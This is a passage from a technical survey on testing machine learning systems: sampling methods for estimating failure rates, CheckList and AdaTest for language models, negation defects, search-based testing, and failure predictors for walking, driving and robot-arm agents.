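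A poor choice of q can make the estimate much worse. If the tester draws from the larger group only 1% of the time, the expected number of failures rises to 99, but each confident failure has a weight of 95. In about 99.5% of samples, no confident failure turns up and the estimate is close to 1.0%. In the rest, a single confident failure adds 19 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is 1.4 points, three times that of random sampling, but in most samples the tester would see no sign of a problem.

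A tester cannot estimate the failure rate by weighting the top 500 photographs on the DeepGini list, because the others had no chance of selection. Every photograph that might fail needs some chance of entering the sample.

### DeepEST and DeepSample

Guerriero and colleagues built this idea into a method called DeepEST, which draws the first image at random. After that, 80% of draws favour images that a score marks as suspicious, and the other 20% are random. The random draws keep the weight of any failure to about 5 or less, so one confident failure can't distort the estimate as badly as in the example above.

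They compared DeepEST with simple random sampling on five classifiers, using 200 labels and 30 repetitions. One version used confidence as its score, and another combined confidence with distance-based surprise:

| Classifier's accuracy | Failures, random | Failures, confidence | Failures, combined | Precision, confidence | Precision, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (digits) | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
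| 98.7% (digits) | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| 80.7% (CIFAR-10) | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| 93.6% (CIFAR-10) | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 70.5% (CIFAR-100) | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

A precision of 2 means that random sampling would need about twice as many labels for an equally good estimate. The confidence version found between 2.3 and 24 times as many failures as random sampling, but its estimates were less precise for all five classifiers. The combined version found fewer failures but gave better estimates for three of the five. With few labels, random sampling's average estimate for the most accurate classifier was close to the truth, but Guerriero and colleagues suspect this was because failures were so rare. In 18 of 30 runs, random sampling found no failures and estimated the accuracy at 100%.

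Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, then compared eight methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. These are the average numbers of failures for the image classifiers, with 200 labels and with confidence guiding every method except random sampling:

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
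| Random sampling within ten confidence groups | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Draws in proportion to lack of confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Sampling within groups is a form of partition testing in which the model's confidence defines the groups. It was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons, while simple random sampling was among them in 12 and DeepEST in none. Sampling in proportion to lack of confidence was the best compromise, since on digits it found nearly five times as many failures as random sampling and gave estimates that were about as good. On CIFAR-100, where confident failures were common, random sampling gave better estimates. Another method, which first draws a group and then an image within it, gave very inaccurate estimates whenever it drew a confident failure. With some classifiers, that method's error was smaller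 with 50 labels than with 800.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on its weights. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepEST's accuracy estimates were off by 22.7 percentage points on average, against 2.0 for random selection. But they define the estimate as the plain accuracy on the selected inputs, without the weights, so their result is weak evidence of how well DeepEST works when used as intended. Their figures are consistent with the weights having been left out. For one digit classifier with a failure rate of 5.1%, DeepEST's samples contained about 30% failures, and the reported error was 25.6 points.

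Asgari and colleagues did use weights, and still found that looking for failures made the estimates worse. On security flaws, DeepEST guided by confidence found 95 failures with a typical error of 8.5 percentage points, while random sampling found 77 with a typical error of 3.4 points. About 34 random labels would have given an estimate as good as DeepEST's. The most precise method divided the inputs into groups that covered the whole range of scores, and its typical error was between 2.8 and 3.3 points, depending on the score. With the score that gave the smallest error, the method found 76 failures, one fewer than random sampling. Random sampling would have needed about 290 labels to match that error.

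## Language software and tests written for known kinds of mistake

Testers can choose photographs for labeling by using scores from the model under test, but they can also learn from the failures of other models. If several programs that judge the tone of reviews have misread "The food is not poor" as a complaint, the next program may do the same, and a tester can probably find out with a handful of sentences containing "not". This saves effort only if mistakes recur from one model to the next.

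### Why different models make the same mistakes

Developers train language models on much the same public text, so a kind of sentence that is rare in one model's training data is probably rare in another's. Models also learn shortcuts, rules that give the right answer on most training examples but for the wrong reason. Treating every review that contains "awful" as negative usually works, but it fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Any model that learns from reviews could pick up this shortcut. Many models also share an architecture (the arrangement of their layers and connections) or start as copies of the same base model.

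*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that collection, a shared architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the study controlled for these factors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared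 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

Some of the agreement on exam questions may come from faulty answer keys, which mark good models wrong for giving the same right answer. Models can also share mistakes on individual questions without sharing a defect class. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they should if the questions require the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Exam questions may therefore not fall into clear defect classes. Recurring classes seem more likely in grammar, where a tester can say in advance which sentences belong together.

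### What a suspicion is worth

Suppose class j contains a share wⱼ of the inputs that users send. From experience with earlier models, the tester thinks that the new model has the defect with probability πⱼ. If it does, it fails on a share φⱼ of the inputs in the class, and if it doesn't, it fails on none of them. A targeted test, meaning one input from the class, finds a failure with probability πⱼ·φⱼ. A random test finds one with probability Σ wᵢ·πᵢ·φᵢ, where the sum covers every class, including those nobody has thought of. If a targeted test costs c times as much as a random one, targeting finds more failures for the same money whenever

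πⱼ·φⱼ > c · Σ wᵢ·πᵢ·φᵢ.

Suppose negated sentences make up 2% of inputs, one new model in four has trouble with them, and such a model gets 40% of them wrong. A test that uses a negated sentence then finds a failure with probability 25% × 40%, or 10%. A random test has only a 2% chance of using a negated sentence, so it finds a negation failure with probability 0.2%. If all other kinds of input add 1.8 percentage points, a random test has a 2% chance of finding any failure. The tester can therefore pay up to five times as much for a negated sentence as for a random one.

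The targeted test's chance of finding a defect does not depend on the share wⱼ, so targeting improves most on random testing when the class is rare. Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing follows the same logic, except that here the suspicion is based on other models.

But all the tests in a class depend on whether the model has the defect, which is uncertain. In this example, there is a 75% chance that the new model handles negation well, and if it does, even a thousand negated sentences will reveal no failures. After four passing tests, the probability that the model has the defect falls from 25% to about 4%, and a fifth test has a 1.7% chance of finding a failure. A random test has a slightly higher chance, so the tester should move on to another class. A tester who wants to find distinct defects should also move on after confirming a failure.

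A list of suspected classes makes this possible. Suppose the tester has 100 tests and a list of 20 classes, all with the same π and φ as negation, and no failures occur outside the list. About five of the 20 defects will exist on average. The table gives the number that each method is expected to find:

| Share of inputs in each class | Five tests in every class | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
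| 2% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 4.6 | 0.2 |

Random testing finds almost no defects when the kinds of mistake are rare, but when they are common it finds more than half as many as designed tests do, without anyone having to list the kinds first.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea into a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a table whose rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, negation, coping with typing errors, and following the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

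- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint to an airline, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a message, for example, should not make its tone more positive.

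Like other metamorphic tests, invariance and directional tests need no labels, so a tester can run them on any real messages. But an invariance test will miss an error if the program gives the same wrong answer for the original message and the altered one.

Templates let a tester produce many sentences with little effort. A tester can turn "I didn't love the food" into a template with gaps for the negation, the verb and the noun. Five negations, ten verbs and 20 nouns then give 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the gaps.

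Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on the commercial services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for judging the tone of a text. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models, after training them on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test or example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
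| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Swapping two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
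| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

Several of these defects appear in more than one system. Four of the five systems failed on more than 80% of sentences with the negation at the end. RoBERTa, the fifth, got most of them right, although it has nearly the same architecture as BERT and learned from the same reviews. A tester cannot estimate π from the table, because Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates.

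BERT and RoBERTa had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on ordinary film reviews, and 91.5% and 93.9% on the 18% of those reviews that contained some form of negation. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that ordinary test scores can hide the lack of a basic skill. The figures also show that "negated sentences" is too broad a class. A tester who drew only negated reviews from the ordinary test set would have found only about a sixth more failures than one who drew the same number of reviews from the whole set. The high failure rates appear only for negations in certain positions, which are apparently too rare in film reviews to affect the score much.

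Defects also differed between models on other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate at recognising duplicate questions. But in a test of whether they could distinguish a question about someone's life before taking a job from one about their life afterwards, BERT failed every case and RoBERTa failed none. A larger version of BERT that answered questions about short texts got every question with a negation wrong. After reading that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, it answered "Mark" to "Who is not an actor?"

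### Do people find more with a list?

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 18 people with experience of language software to test BERT on duplicate questions for two hours. One group of six received no guidance, another a list of capabilities, and another both the list and the templates. These are the averages per person:

| | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
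| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the additional bugs found. The templates multiplied the number of examples by 40 but added less than one bug per person, and that small increase could be due to chance because each group had only six people. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but another person who rated them later gave nearly the same totals.

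The unguided group also wrote its own examples, so the study compares designed tests with other designed tests and provides little evidence about random testing. BERT got about 9% of ordinary question pairs wrong, and the participants had a labelled set of such pairs. Running BERT on 200 randomly chosen pairs would have produced about 18 failures without anyone writing a test, but nobody counted how many different bugs such a sample would reveal.

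In a separate trial, the Microsoft team responsible for the commercial service spent about five hours with CheckList. The service had been on sale for some time, and the team already had its own negation tests. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. Ribeiro and colleagues, who helped write the software for the tests, do not say how many bugs the team found.

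### AdaTest and a language model that proposes tests

People think of new sentences slowly, and they vary a lot in how good they are at it. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave this part of the work to a language model, GPT-3. Their tool, AdaTest, works as follows:

1. The tester picks a topic and supplies a few example tests, which the program under test may pass.
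2. GPT-3 writes many similar ones, typically 25 to 150.
3. AdaTest runs them all and sorts them by how close the program came to failing.
4. The tester looks at the top few, accepts those that are valid and sorts them into subtopics.
5. GPT-3 uses the accepted tests as examples for the next round.

The tests get harder with each round. One tester tried to find negative sentences that the program would mistake for positive ones, and the program's confidence that the sentence was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a sentence saying the pizza wasn't any good, and then to 0.94 for one saying the eggs weren't very good.

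Ten experts tested a commercial service and a text generator with AdaTest and CheckList, for eight minutes at a time. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after Ribeiro and Lundberg removed near-duplicates. Some of these failures were in topics where CheckList's templates had produced failure rates of 4% or less. For example, the commercial service classified "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" neutral. A model can therefore pass a template test with hundreds of sentences on a topic and still fail on other sentences in that topic.

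In another trial, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a moderation program labeled toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed their own. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. Participants also had trouble judging validity for other people. When they wrote statements for the political side they didn't belong to, people from that side were only half as likely to confirm that they might post them. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version of the tool that lets testers answer "Not sure".

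AdaTest also produced some direct evidence of recurrence. Ribeiro and Lundberg ran a small set of tests built for Microsoft's service on Google's, which immediately failed tests on most topics. It passed the tests about immigration, but one round of new suggestions found failures there too, such as "I am an immigrant myself", which it labeled negative. Amazon's service passed the enlarged set of immigration tests but failed new ones after one more round. In these cases, failures recurred more by topic than by exact sentence. The researchers give no failure counts for the comparison, so it doesn't provide a value for π either.

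### Negation in the models of 2026

The larger BERT's mistake with "Who is not an actor?" still occurs in much more capable models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions from six existing datasets, producing, for example, "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among questions a model had answered correctly before the negation was added, the eight models tested repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Larger models in the same family did better. Across three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the rate fell from 61% for the smallest to 37% for the largest.

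The models were more likely to repeat an answer they were confident about. Yoon, Lim and colleagues traced this to how the open models process negation. A negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a default alternative, such as "Paris" when the question asks for a capital. The model repeats the original answer if that answer is too strong or is itself the default. Uncertainty scores would therefore be a poor guide to this defect, but a small sample of targeted tests almost always finds it.

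But few users ask what is not the capital of Spain, and those who do may have made a typing error. The researchers checked that their questions were grammatical and clear, but explicitly did not require them to sound natural. The high failure rate therefore applies to a kind of question that may be very rare in real use.

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle negation in formal puzzles. Each puzzle gave the model a set of rules, such as "x is true if y is not true", and told it how to interpret "not". Some puzzles contained loops, so the right answer depended on the interpretation. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the interpretation. In an invariance test that changed only the order of the rules, these smaller models gave inconsistent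 answers in more than half of the cases.

Claude Sonnet 5 passes every test in one set of negation tests and fails two fifths of another. Negation covers several classes of defect, and training can remove one without removing the others. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation appears as a prefix, as in "unlikely", instead of as "not". It also describes a study by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the question contained a simple negation. Defects of that kind deserve tests even if they are rare.

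Models can fail negated questions for reasons other than the negation. In *SciTrek* (2025), 13 models answered questions about long collections of scientific articles. On the 132 questions with a negation, no model scored above 19% and seven scored below 5%. But most of these questions also required the model to work out relations between articles, and models often went wrong by miscounting references. To attribute the failures to negation, a tester would also need to ask the same questions without it, as Yoon, Lim and colleagues did.

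### Invariance tests on language models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 invariance and directional rules from 44 earlier papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. The rates depended heavily on the rule and the task but varied little between the three models, which supports the argument from recurrence. A tester can begin on a new model with the rules that exposed failures in an earlier one.

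However, when the researchers checked 937 of the reports by hand, only about 60% were real failures, so the true failure rate was probably closer to 11%. Some changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, can slightly alter a sentence's meaning, and the model may be right to change its answer. If a person takes a minute to check each report, finding a real failure takes about 100 seconds on average.

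### Searching among kinds of prompt

A tester can list the features of a prompt, rather than known defects, and let a program search for combinations that cause failures. *STELLAR* (2026) does this with content, style and disturbances such as misspellings. Eight features with five values each give 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds each. The program starts with random combinations. A language model turns each one into a request, such as a slangy question about Italian restaurants, and the program scores the tested system's reply. It then mixes and alters the combinations that produced the worst replies.

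In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared versions of this search with random and combinatorial testing. They ran more than a million tests in 18 setups, covering unsafe requests, restaurant searches in a car, and control of windows and heating. Guided search found substantially more failures than either alternative in nearly every setup. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo gained little by merely spreading their prompts out. Guided search probably gains more because it returns to areas where the system has already done badly.

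A search for failures tends to stay near those it has already found. The original search found many failures of few types, so Sorokin and colleagues added a reward for being far from earlier failures and regularly replaced some passing tests with new ones. This version found fewer failures but more types of failure in all five systems they tested. The best compromise between number and variety came from generating a batch of random candidates for each replacement and taking the one farthest from earlier failures, much as adaptive random testing does.

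The result is good evidence that guided search works better than uniform random sampling of features. It doesn't show how often drivers would encounter these failures, because real requests are not spread evenly over slang, spelling errors and types of restaurant. Language models also judged the replies, and a search for bad scores will tend to find the judges' mistakes as well as real failures.

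### What lists miss

A list of tests can only cover mistakes that someone has thought of. The Microsoft team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints such as "I wish it was good", which Ribeiro and colleagues had not included in their tests. Passing the tests on a topic also proves little about that topic. The commercial services all correctly judged "I am a black woman" to be neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them fair.

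In the formula, unlisted classes add to a random test's chance of finding a failure but not to a targeted test's. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the budget for random inputs and to add each new class they reveal to the list.

Template sentences can also be odd. Few customers would write "It isn't a lousy customer service", one of CheckList's examples. A failure rate on such sentences estimates φ for the template but doesn't measure how common the problem is among users. If the program fails on 1,000 sentences from one template, the tester has probably found only one defect.

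### When developers train on the tests

After finding a defect, developers can rewrite the prompt or filter the program's answers. But as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, the cause may lie in the model's billions of parameters, which leaves further training as the main way to remove it. Training on the failing sentences makes them useless as tests, because the model may have learned the answers. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept having to replace these tests because AdaTest can quickly produce new ones. Replacing CheckList tests is a bigger problem because they take longer to write. Published tests may also accidentally end up in later models' training data.

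A successful repair also lowers π for the whole class. If the chance that the model has the negation defect falls from 25% to 2%, a targeted test finds a failure with probability 0.8%, less than half the chance for a random test, so the tester should spend the money elsewhere.

But a better score doesn't always mean a successful repair. Yoon, Lim and colleagues trained a Gemma model on negated questions in the ordinary way, by showing it acceptable answers. On new questions from the same dataset, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97%. But the model had mostly learned to give one stock answer for each category of question. On average, the most common answer in a category rose from 9% of the model's replies to 92%. When the stock answer was also the one to avoid, the share of answers that changed fell from 34% to 19%. A training method that required a larger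 correction when the model was more confident also raised the overall share to 97%, but kept the answers varied.

Repairs can harm other abilities too. When Ribeiro and Lundberg took a model that recognises duplicate questions and trained it on CheckList sentences from six failing topics, its accuracy on a difficult outside dataset fell from 44% to 33%. Training on several rounds of AdaTest sentences, with new tests after each repair, raised it to 54%. In the tone-judging task, training on CheckList sentences caused no such drop, but a first repair could still overcorrect. After learning that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, a model also began to call "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral.

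For ordinary programs, Hamlet and Taylor saw no reason to expect more faults in a class once programmers had fixed the ones that tests exposed there. Language models often still fail in classes that have been repaired. Ribeiro and Lundberg used AdaTest to repair a model for six topics until they found it hard to make the model fail. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes further tests of that model, in which a new tool, CoDev, quickly found about five more kinds of mistake within each topic.

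## Walkers and robot arms whose failures can be predicted

Walking robots and simulated drivers that learn by trial and error tend to keep some of their early weaknesses, much as language models keep some after a repair. A tester who knows where an earlier version fell over or crashed can therefore make a good guess about where the finished version will fail.

A failure predictor turns such guesses into a method:

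1. Collect results from past attempts. Each result describes a situation, such as the shape of a road, and records whether the system failed in it.
2. Train a small model to estimate the chance of failure from the situation alone.
3. Draw many new situations at random and score them with the predictor, without running them.
4. Run the system in the situation with the highest score.
5. Add the result to the record, retrain the predictor if it is meant to keep learning, and repeat from step 3.

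Scoring a situation takes very little computing compared with running a robot or a slow simulator. DeepGini ranks photographs similarly, but calculates its scores from the classifier's probabilities. A driving policy outputs steering commands, which usually give little sign of how close it is to a crash, so the tester has to learn the scores from past results.

### Falls that happen once in 110,000 attempts

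In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose and failed if the head dropped below 70 centimetres.

The finished humanoid agents were hard to test because they rarely fell. The median agent failed once in 110,000 attempts, and its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000. Testing it for as many attempts as it was trained on would be expected to produce only two or three falls, far too few to train a model to predict failures. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, and the researchers already had the results from training. They trained the predictor on those results, leaving out the beginning of training, when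 the agent failed too often for its failures to be informative.

For each test, the predictor scored 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, and the researchers ran the one with the highest score. These are the median results for five agents on each task:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts per failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
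| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Even with training time included, testing with the predictor found a failure 27 times as fast as random testing in driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid. These figures imply that a designed test took roughly 1.4 times as long as a random one in driving and four times as long for the humanoid. Both ratios are far smaller than the factor by which the number of attempts fell.

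The comparison was fair to random testing in that both methods drew from the same tracks and poses, so the predictor could not gain an advantage by proposing impossible ones. But for the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested the version of each agent that seemed most reliable, which made random testing look slower than it would have on a typical version. They also stopped counting at the first failure, so a predictor that led to the same kind of fall every time would have done just as well.

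Weights like those in DeepEST reduced the number of attempts needed to estimate the failure rate θ to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 11,000 to 750 for driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. Estimates this good would have been unlikely if the predictor had given very low scores to some common kind of failure, so they give some reassurance that it did not.

A developer can also use the predictor to decide which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. After 500,000 random attempts, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers quickly found failures in the weaker versions and picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so choosing the last version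 would have been a poor alternative.

### Do weak and strong versions fail in similar places?

The method assumes that the situations most likely to make an early version of an agent fail are also the most likely to make the finished version fail. Suppose an early version of a driving agent crashes on 40% of sharp bends and 4% of gentle ones, while the finished version crashes on 0.4% and 0.04%. A predictor trained on the early version overstates both risks a hundredfold, but it still ranks sharp bends above gentle ones, which is all the search needs.

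If later training fixes the problem with sharp bends but makes the car swerve on long straights, the predictor will still score sharp bends highest. Since the tester runs only the highest-scoring track out of 1,000, the car might never drive a long straight during testing. Passing every test would then be weaker evidence of safety than passing the same number of random tests. Uesato and colleagues accept that their method is insufficient if the finished agent fails in entirely new ways. They suggest running random tests alongside it, which at worst doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone.

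Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, collected data that put the assumption to a direct test. They took thousands of situations from the training records of three agents and ran the finished agents in them again. One agent parked a car, one kept a humanoid upright, and one drove along a winding road. The percentages below follow approximately from their counts:

| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
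|---|---|---|---|
| Situations run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Failures that became passes | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Passes that became failures | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of old failures that failed again | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Share of old passes that now failed | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |

A later version was roughly ten times as likely to fail in a situation where an earlier version had failed as in one the earlier version had handled, and for parking the difference was much larger. This supports the assumption well as a general tendency. But more than half of the finished humanoid's failures were in situations an earlier version had handled. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a simulated robot can fall on one attempt and stay upright on the next from the same starting pose.

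The simplest way to use the assumption is to replay old failures without a predictor. For the median humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues, this took 10,000 attempts per failure, far fewer than random testing needed but far more than the predictor needed. For one agent, none of the old failures made it fall again. An agent can learn to handle the exact poses that once made it fall and still fall from similar ones.

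### Changing old failures into new ones

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, went beyond scoring random situations. Their tool, Indago, can start from an old failure and change it step by step, for example by turning the car or moving a bend, to raise the predicted chance of failure. One version, hill climbing, improves a single situation at a time. Another, a genetic search, keeps a whole population of situations and combines the most promising ones. They tested parking, humanoid and driving agents and counted the failures in 100 tests, averaged over ten runs:

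| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest-scoring random situation, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic search from old failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying old failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The predictors behind these results were not very accurate. When the parking predictor predicted a failure, it was right only 24% of the time, and it missed 83% of the failures in a separate set of situations. This was still enough to find 13 to 27 times as many failures as random testing, because far fewer than 24% of random situations fail. Replaying old failures worked best on parking, so it is worth trying this easier method first.

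The method that found the most failures did not always find the most varied ones. In parking, nearly all the failures found by the genetic search came from one group of similar situations, while hill climbing found half as many failures but found some in every group. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, therefore changed the genetic search to reward tests for differing from earlier ones as well as for predicted failure. It then found up to 83% more distinct kinds of failure in driving and up to 40% more in parking.

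Biagiola and Tonella also checked that the failures were valid by training the agents further in the situations where they had failed. The agents learned to handle those situations, so none of the tests had been impossible to pass, as a turn too sharp for the car would be.

In another experiment, they trained new agents under easier conditions so that replaying old failures would rarely work. Replay then found only one or two failures in 100 tests. Hill climbing from random situations, guided by a predictor, found about three on each task. They then trained the predictor on how close the agent had come to failing, such as how far the car had strayed from the middle of the road. With this predictor, the search found 12 failures for the humanoid and ten in driving, but still only three on parking. Near misses can therefore help when old failures are scarce, though someone has to decide how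 to measure them for each task.

Searches that start from old failures can also seem more effective than they are, because they may find the same failures again. In one driving trial by Xu and colleagues, about 37 of 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of failures already in the training record. The researchers excluded such copies from their main results. Their own predictor learns how an attempt unfolds from moment to moment, and scores a new situation by simulating several attempts. Its best versions found 14.5 new failures in 50 tests on parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. Random testing found fewer than one each in parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid.

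The driving comparison may exaggerate the predictor's advantage. The finished agent failed in 12.8% of the situations from its training record, so 50 random draws from that record would contain about six failures. Xu and colleagues drew their random tests from a road generator, and the agent almost never failed on them, so the generated roads were apparently easier than those in the record. If the random tests had come from the record, the predictor would have found about twice as many failures as random testing, rather than more than 12 times as many.

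### FATE-VLA and 200 attempts to pick something up

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Their developers often don't release training records, so an outside tester may have no earlier failures to train a failure predictor on. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) solved this by training the predictor during the test.

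The researchers tested four models, EO-1, GR00T-N1.6, π0 and OpenVLA, in a simulator. The only task was to pick up an object, which the models had done better than other tasks in earlier studies. Each scene contained one of seven objects (a drink can, a plastic bottle, an eggplant, a carrot, an apple, a spoon or a sponge) at some position and angle on a table. The model passed if the robot gripped the object and lifted it. They ran every method ten times, with 200 scenes in each run.

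The first few scenes come from adaptive random testing, because the predictor has nothing to learn from yet. Once the record contains at least one pass and one failure, the researchers train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees, and retrain it after every scene. In one version of the method, new candidates come partly from the neighbourhood of earlier failures. Each candidate gets the score

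score = α · p + (1 − α) · d,

where p is the predicted chance of failure and d is the distance to the nearest scene already run. The distances are rescaled so that the nearest candidate gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. The weight α is i/200 for scene number i, up to a maximum of 0.85, so the search favours unfamiliar scenes at first and likely failures later.

Suppose there are three candidates. The robot has already dropped the spoon close to the position in the first one, no earlier scene resembles the apple in the far corner, and the sponge is somewhere in between:

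| Candidate | p | d | Score at scene 50 (α = 0.25) | Score at scene 100 (α = 0.5) | Score at scene 170 (α = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon near an earlier failure | 0.9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | **0.77** |
| Apple in the far corner | 0.2 | 1 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Sponge near the edge | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | **0.65** | 0.69 |

The tester would run the apple at scene 50, the sponge at scene 100 and the spoon at scene 170. At scene 50, for instance, the sponge scores 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.6, or about 0.63.

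Kanwal and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which sorts the candidates by distance and runs the farthest one predicted to fail. In the example, it would skip the apple and run the sponge, whatever the scene number.

These are the median shares of scenes that failed:

| Model | Random testing | Adaptive random testing | Sorted by distance | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
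| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

For GR00T-N1.6, the best version found about 131 failures in 200 scenes, compared with 71 for random testing. Adaptive random testing, which spreads the scenes apart without predicting failures, improved on random testing by about one percentage point, so nearly all the improvement came from the predictor.

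OpenVLA failed so often that no method could do much better than random testing. *VLAMotor* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that prefers scenes unlike the model's training data. Of the 1,200 tests the method chose, 1,108 failed. But in a comparison on OpenVLA and an older model, RT-1, the method improved failure detection by only 6.76% over a tool that generates scenes at random.

### More failures on the same seven objects

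The extra failures in FATE-VLA revealed few new problems, at least by the researchers' own measures. They counted how many of the seven objects had at least one failure, and the share of positions on the table where a failure occurred:

| Model | Objects, random | Objects, sorted | Objects, weighted | Positions, random | Positions, sorted | Positions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 96.1% | 92.9% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 71.3% | 71.1% |
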